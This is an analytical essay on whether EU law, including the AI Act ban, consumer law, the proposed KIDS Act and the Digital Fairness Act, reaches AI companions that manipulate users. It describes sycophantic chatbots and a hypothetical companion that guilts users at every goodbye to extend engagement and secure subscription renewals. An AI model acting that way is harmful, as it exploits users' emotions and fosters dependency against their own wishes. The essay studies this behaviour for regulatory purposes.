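A randomised trial gives limited support to the idea that chatbots displace friends. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 people. Some discussed personal problems with an AI that affirmed whatever they thought, and others with a neutral one. Afterwards, the first group was slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale) but spent no less time with other people. In a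 separate experiment, 55% chose the affirming AI over neutral and challenging ones, mostly because it was easy to talk to and made them feel understood. A provider could reasonably argue from this that it was giving people what they wanted.

### Whether psychological harm counts

The guidelines explicitly list psychological harm, so SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique describes them incorrectly when it argues that the requirement of significant harm often excludes it. Article 5 also does not require physical harm, although the clinic recommends that the Act recognise dependency and emotional manipulation without such a requirement.

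The clinic may still be right in practice. The Commission says psychological harm is hard to measure and looks for "objective and observable effects", but most of the studies above rely on people rating their own feelings. Researchers can detect a difference of 0.19 points on a seven-point scale across hundreds of people, but nobody could observe it in one person's life. Psychological harm counts in law, but most of the harm researchers have measured so far is too slight to qualify.

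### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, an adult with no listed vulnerability talks to a companion every day. Each time the user says goodbye, the companion replies that it will be miserable alone. The user stays five minutes longer, or about 30 hours a year, and renews a subscription they had meant to cancel. The example favors critics of the ban, because the guilt-inducing message in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment added only 26 seconds, which would total under three hours a year.

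Selling the companion in the EU meets the first condition. The second is probably met too, because the message uses guilt to override the user's stated wish, and the provider need not have intended harm.

Material distortion is arguable. The renewal is a clear decision that the user would not otherwise have made, and the extra time counts as changed behaviour under the guidelines. But the user knows what they are paying for and how to leave. An authority would have to argue that repeatedly making the user feel guilty appreciably impaired their ability to decide, and a court might find the effect too slight.

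The case almost certainly fails the harm test. The loss of thirty hours and a subscription fee is real, but the user can recover from it, and nothing suggests psychological injury. The conclusion would be the same if a million users were in the same position.

If the user is twelve, Article 5(1)(b) applies, and an authority no longer has to show that the system impaired the user's ability to make an informed decision. It must still show that the system exploits the child's age and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Five minutes a day probably isn't enough by itself. However, the Commission treats anxiety and dependency in children as harms and recommends precaution when the effects are uncertain. The companion's legality is therefore doubtful, where before it was almost certainly lawful, and it could be found unlawful if there were evidence that its design tends to make children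 anxious or dependent.

**Growing isolation.** In this case, the user is again an adult but gradually stops seeing friends over the year. The harm is lasting and cumulative, and it could be significant, particularly if the user becomes depressed. The difficulty is now proving that the companion caused it. The provider would say that the user turned to the companion because they were already withdrawing, and existing studies cannot rule that out. The outcome is therefore open, though the authority's case would be much stronger if the companion had also discouraged the user from seeing friends.

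**Self-harm.** Suppose the adult keeps their friends but injures themselves after one of the companion's pleas. The harm is plainly significant, so the remaining questions are whether the manipulation led to it and whether the provider could have foreseen it. The ban probably applies if the user acted out of guilt at leaving and the provider knew of similar incidents, but probably not if the cause was a bereavement that the provider knew nothing about.

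### The problem of proof

A user could not rely on average effects to prove that the design had caused their dependency. Kirk and colleagues' figures imply that about 25% of people with a relationship-seeking AI showed the dependency pattern, against about 21% with a relationship-avoiding one. Most of those who showed it with the relationship-seeking AI would therefore probably have shown it anyway, and the data don't identify the rest. The same is true in the stronger comparison, where the conversations were also emotional and the implied rates are about 27% and 18%.

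A regulator is better placed, because it can rely on what a design is likely to do across many users. But trials are good at detecting mild, common effects, whereas the ban covers serious ones, which may be rare. If a design led one user in 10,000 to self-harm, a trial with 2,000 participants would probably record no cases, while an app with ten million users would lead to a thousand. Researchers also have to protect their participants. Kirk and colleagues rightly monitored theirs throughout, but this made the worst outcomes less likely to appear.

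Providers hold the records that could fill this gap. They can see whose sessions grew longer, who began talking through the night and what changed after an update. Outside researchers usually cannot see this data. De Freitas and colleagues had to simulate users, and Zhang and colleagues could not find out whether Character.AI had altered its model or moderation rules during their study. Fang and colleagues analysed more than 300,000 messages, but several of the researchers worked for OpenAI.

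Users can sometimes hand over their own conversations, as Guingrich and Graziano asked their participants to do. One person's log may contain the manipulative messages and the person's responses, but it cannot show how they would have fared with a different product. Knox and colleagues consider a person harmed if they are worse off than they would have been without the companion, or with a more responsibly designed one. A provider that tests different versions of its companion on different users may already have the data for such a comparison.

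## What could reach the manipulation that the ban misses?

The harm is probably too slight for Article 5(1)(a) to ban a companion that makes an adult feel guilty at every goodbye and so gains a few minutes of use a day and a renewed subscription. Lawmakers and regulators could respond by widening the ban, using existing consumer and data protection law, or adopting the two laws the Commission proposed in autumn 2026. The main rules differ in what an authority would have to show.

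| Rule | What an authority must show | Who is protected | Status, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | A prohibited technique, material distortion and likely significant harm | Everyone | In force |
| UCPD | An unfair practice likely to change a transactional decision | Consumers | In force |
| KIDS Act, Article 14 | A simulated relationship likely to create emotional dependency | Minors | Proposed |
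| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 | An interface likely to deceive, manipulate or otherwise materially distort economic behaviour | Consumers | Proposed |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 | A feature that encourages compulsive or excessive use, without the required controls | Consumers | Proposed |

### Widening Article 5

Courts could bring more companions under the ban by reading its terms broadly. Boine argues for wider readings of "subliminal" and "purposeful", which would help against a provider that blames the manipulation on its model's training. These readings would do little for the adult in the example above, whose case fails on the harm requirement.

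Matija Franklin, Philip Moreira Tomei and Rebecca Gorman proposed changes to other parts of the test while the Act was still under negotiation. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), they proposed extending "behaviour" to include preferences, because what people want and what they do influence each other. This wider definition would fit companions well, since a user may come to prefer a chatbot to their friends long before making any decision that an authority could point to.

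They also proposed defining an informed decision by four elements: comprehension, accurate information, freedom from manipulation and an understanding of the AI's influence. Including freedom from manipulation is somewhat circular in a ban on manipulation. Requiring an understanding of the AI's influence would be more useful, because someone can know that a companion is a machine without knowing that it was rewarded in training for keeping users talking. The final Act refers only to behaviour and does not define an informed decision.

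To cover slight manipulation, lawmakers would have to lower the harm requirement or remove it, as Boine recommends. The Act's highest fines would then apply to conduct that does most users very little harm. A narrower amendment could keep the requirement but state that lasting dependency is itself a significant harm. This would cover users who feel unable to stop, but not a user who loses five minutes a day. The Commission could also say this in its guidelines without new legislation, although a court could disagree.

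Under Article 112, as adopted in 2024, the Commission must assess once a year whether the list of banned practices needs amending, and must send its findings to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. The Commission has delegated power to amend the list of high-risk uses, but changing the list of banned practices requires ordinary legislation.

EU legislation can move quickly. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the AI Act* (2026) dates the Commission's draft of the Digital Omnibus on AI to 19 November 2025, and the law was in force by August 2026. It added the ban on AI that generates child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexual images. A ban on fostering dependency would be harder to draft and to agree on. An inspector can tell from an image whether it is illegal, and hardly anyone defends such images. But many users value the warmth that can also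 make them dependent.

### Using existing consumer and data protection law

The UCPD already protects adults and has no significant-harm test. The explanatory memorandum to the European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) calls the directive a "general safety net". The directive applies to any trader that targets consumers in the EU, wherever the trader is based. It covers conduct before, during and after a transaction, so it also covers a companion's behaviour towards existing subscribers.

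An authority must still show that the practice is likely to affect a transactional decision. Renewing a subscription clearly qualifies. Staying in a conversation probably does too, under the interpretation Krook takes from the Commission's 2021 guidance. *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) includes continued use of a service among the interpretations of the directive that have emerged over the years and that the new proposal would write into law. Until then, a provider can argue that the guidance is not binding and that time spent on a free service is not a transaction.

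The directive's rules on aggressive practices may fit some companions better. Article 9(c) lists, as one sign of an aggressive practice, a trader exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. A companion that uses a user's bereavement to sell a premium subscription comes close to this. But the trader must be aware of the misfortune, and it is debatable whether a company is aware of what a user has told only its chatbot.

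Enforcement of consumer law has been weak. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), who advises European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, writes in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that existing law often already prohibits deceptive design. Domínguez de Olazábal attributes the spread of these practices partly to the complex legal assessments regulators must make to establish unfairness. Goutbeek (2026), a fellow at the Brussels think tank European Policy Centre, also considers existing EU regulation insufficient for AI companions and makes three proposals for the Digital Fairness Act.

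In 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the American company behind Replika, €5 million under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The authority found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and had no working age checks, even though the company said it excluded minors. Mills considers age verification the most immediate compliance test for other companion providers.

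The authority did not include manipulation among the breaches, although it had cited risks to children and emotionally fragile people when it first restricted Replika in February 2023. Luka could therefore correct every breach without changing what Replika tells a user who wants to leave.

The GDPR restricts the use of data about people's health or sex life, so it could have a more direct effect when a companion uses such data to keep someone engaged. But a user's explicit consent can lift that restriction, and a devoted user will often give it.

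### The KIDS Act: protection for minors

Article 14 of the proposed KIDS Act covers AI companions and "general conversational chatbots" that minors can access. Their providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the effect more broadly, saying that chatbots could no longer act as "human friends" to minors. As worded, Article 14 would still allow a friendly character that is unlikely to make minors emotionally dependent.

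This test is much easier to meet than the one in Article 5(1)(b) of the AI Act, because likely dependency would be enough, without proof of exploitation, material distortion or significant harm. It is doubtful whether the AI Act bans a companion that tells a twelve-year-old every evening that it will be miserable alone, but such a companion would be difficult to defend under Article 14.

Roeingh sets out several more specific duties in the proposal. By default, a chatbot could not reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. Social networks, video platforms and games could not switch on an embedded companion automatically, display it prominently or encourage minors to use it. Providers would also have to assess risks before release and monitor them afterwards, although micro and small enterprises would be exempt from the monitoring.

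Roeingh asks how a provider can test for harm that emerges slowly. A companion might remember that a child was lonely yesterday, say it missed them, promise always to be there and invite them back whenever they feel misunderstood. A reviewer who checked each message would probably approve them all, but over several months the child might come to rely on the companion and turn less to other people.

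Providers could test their companions in long conversations with a simulated child, much as De Freitas and colleagues simulated users saying goodbye. These tests would be cheap and would expose guilt-inducing or possessive replies, but they would not measure how those replies affect a real child.

A randomised trial like Kirk and colleagues' could measure the effect. In theirs, signs of dependency appeared in adults within four weeks. But it would be hard to justify deliberately exposing children to a design to find out whether it makes them dependent. Results for adults may not apply to children, and Roeingh notes that one design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently.

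The best evidence would therefore come after release, from providers' usage records. This makes the exemption for small firms a serious weakness. Under the EU's usual definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 employees and an annual turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. A company of that size can run a companion with very many young users, especially if it rents its language model from another company.

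Larger providers would still assess their own products. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) supports applying one set of rules to companions and general chatbots, but asks for clearer definitions and independent verification of the protections. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI.

Article 14's wording could be criticised as too vague to follow. A chatbot can feel like a friend through consistent empathy and agreement, even if it never calls itself one. Roeingh points out that such behaviour can come from a model's training, which Article 14 does not expressly address, and sees a potential gap there. The gap may be small in practice, because Article 14 covers system behaviours as well as features. A provider whose model became clingy through training would have to retrain it or stop the behaviour some other way.

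The rule on memory protects users but can also remove a benefit. Memory strengthens attachment by making a companion feel like someone who knows the user. But a chatbot with no memory of a child mentioning suicidal thoughts the previous evening may miss a warning sign. The safety exception is meant for such cases, though a provider would have to decide what to store before knowing how the conversation will develop.

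A lonely teenager might also find an AI companion that remembers less to be less comforting. It is unclear how much comfort would be lost, because the trial in which a chatbot did no better than a journal involved university students who had not sought out a companion.

Others think the proposal should go further. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents consent, according to its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*. The Commission proposed a minimum age for social media but took a different approach to companions.

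*What Teenagers' AI Use Reveals About the EU Kids Act* (Galissaire, 2026) questions whether the EU's rules match how children use AI. In a YouGov survey of 970 French people aged 11 to 17, 14% of the 11- and 12-year-olds who used generative AI said they confided in it. This supports the decision to cover general chatbots, because a rule or age limit that applied only to products sold as companions would miss children who confide in a chatbot they first used for homework.

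### The Digital Fairness Act: protection for adults

Article 14 would not protect adults, who would have to rely on the Digital Fairness Act. That proposal would repeal the UCPD, move its substance into a regulation that applies directly in every member state, and add a chapter of new rules for digital products. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the KIDS Act are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

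**Manipulative interfaces.** Article 10 would prohibit traders from running an online interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers", or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. It has no significant-harm test. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would bind every trader with an online interface, unlike the similar rule in the Digital Services Act. It would therefore cover one-to-one companion apps. The proposal would also settle the argument about free conversations, because Article 3(3) counts continuing to use a service as a transactional decision.

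The general rule comes with a blacklist of ten deceptive practices, whose effect an authority would not have to prove in each case. One of these practices is repeatedly trying to make people reverse a decision, which a companion seems to do when it keeps pleading after the user has said goodbye.

A provider could reply that the item concerns choices such as cancelling a subscription, or that a model's words are conversation and not part of the interface. In response, the Commission could add emotional pressure at goodbyes to the list. Article 10(3) would let it do so through a delegated act, without a new law. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog predicts a dispute over the limits of that power, because only Parliament and the Council may decide the essential elements of a law.

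**Addictive features.** Article 17 concerns features that can encourage compulsive or excessive use. Domínguez de Olazábal lists autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks and "certain AI interactions" among them. Press reports on a draft leaked shortly before publication gave more detail about the AI interactions. *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026) reports that the draft covered AI systems that simulate human relationships to encourage continued interaction, and gave adults the right to switch such features off. Punto Informatico's *Digital Fairness Act* also reports specific provisions for chatbots that simulate personal relationships.

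Article 17 would reach slow, repeated influence on adults without requiring proof of harm, but it would mostly require an off switch. That works well for autoplay, because users can still watch the videos with it off. On a companion, the simulated relationship is the product, and a user who has become attached to it is unlikely to turn it off. Separate controls would be more useful, because a user might be willing to disable pleas to stay when they say goodbye, or messages saying the companion is lonely, while keeping the character they like.

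The Commission considered requiring companies to turn attention-maximising features off by default for everyone, but rejected this partly out of concern for business models and consumers' experience. Domínguez de Olazábal criticises that decision and notes that 58% of the consultation respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in to such features. The author also fears a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made a legal protection so irritating that people blamed the law. Another risk is that a provider might present the off switch as a defence to a charge of manipulation under Article 10. Lawmakers could prevent this by stating that compliance with Article 17 does not excuse a breach of Article 10.

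The proposal covers loneliness somewhat better than the AI Act does. When a practice targets vulnerable people, authorities can judge it by its effect on them instead of on the average consumer. Article 5(3) would extend vulnerability to any misfortune or circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome this as recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable. Domínguez de Olazábal is more critical, and points out that loneliness or exhaustion can change how people respond to commercial pressure. The gravity test might cover severe loneliness but not the ordinary loneliness that leads many people to download a companion.

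The proposal also gives some weight to losses that would hardly count under the AI Act. Its impact assessment estimates that the measures would prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year, including the value of lost time. 张 reports that businesses would spend an estimated €678 million a year on compliance. The thirty hours a year in the invented example would add up to 30 million hours across a million users, and a consumer regulator could reasonably treat that as a serious problem.

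The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2026), an American think tank, calls "addictive design" a made-up category. It says that no clinical evidence shows these features cause addiction, and argues that a definition based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could extend to books and television. Its criticism of the wording is fair, because "excessive" needs some measure and most people who enjoy a companion every evening are not ill.

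But consumer law does not usually require a diagnosis before people can refuse something, and with an off switch, users who want the feature can keep it. The objection would be stronger against a ban, or against Article 14 of the KIDS Act, which could remove a feature for every young user. Albert, Sax and Helberger (2026), in *Digital Fairness Act*, attribute the problem to business models that reward engagement and to companies having more power and information than their users. That is a reason to regulate the design even where nobody can prove an addiction.

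Companies would have strong reasons to comply. Any breach of the new chapter would automatically count as an unfair practice, and the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover for widespread infringements across the EU. The maximum fine under the AI Act is 7%.

Both laws are still proposals. Organisations were submitting feedback on the KIDS Act in early December 2026. Neither Parliament nor the Council had taken a position on the Digital Fairness Act when it was published in November. Its rules would apply 12 months after it enters into force, which the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog considers short for a law that would require so many companies to redesign their products.
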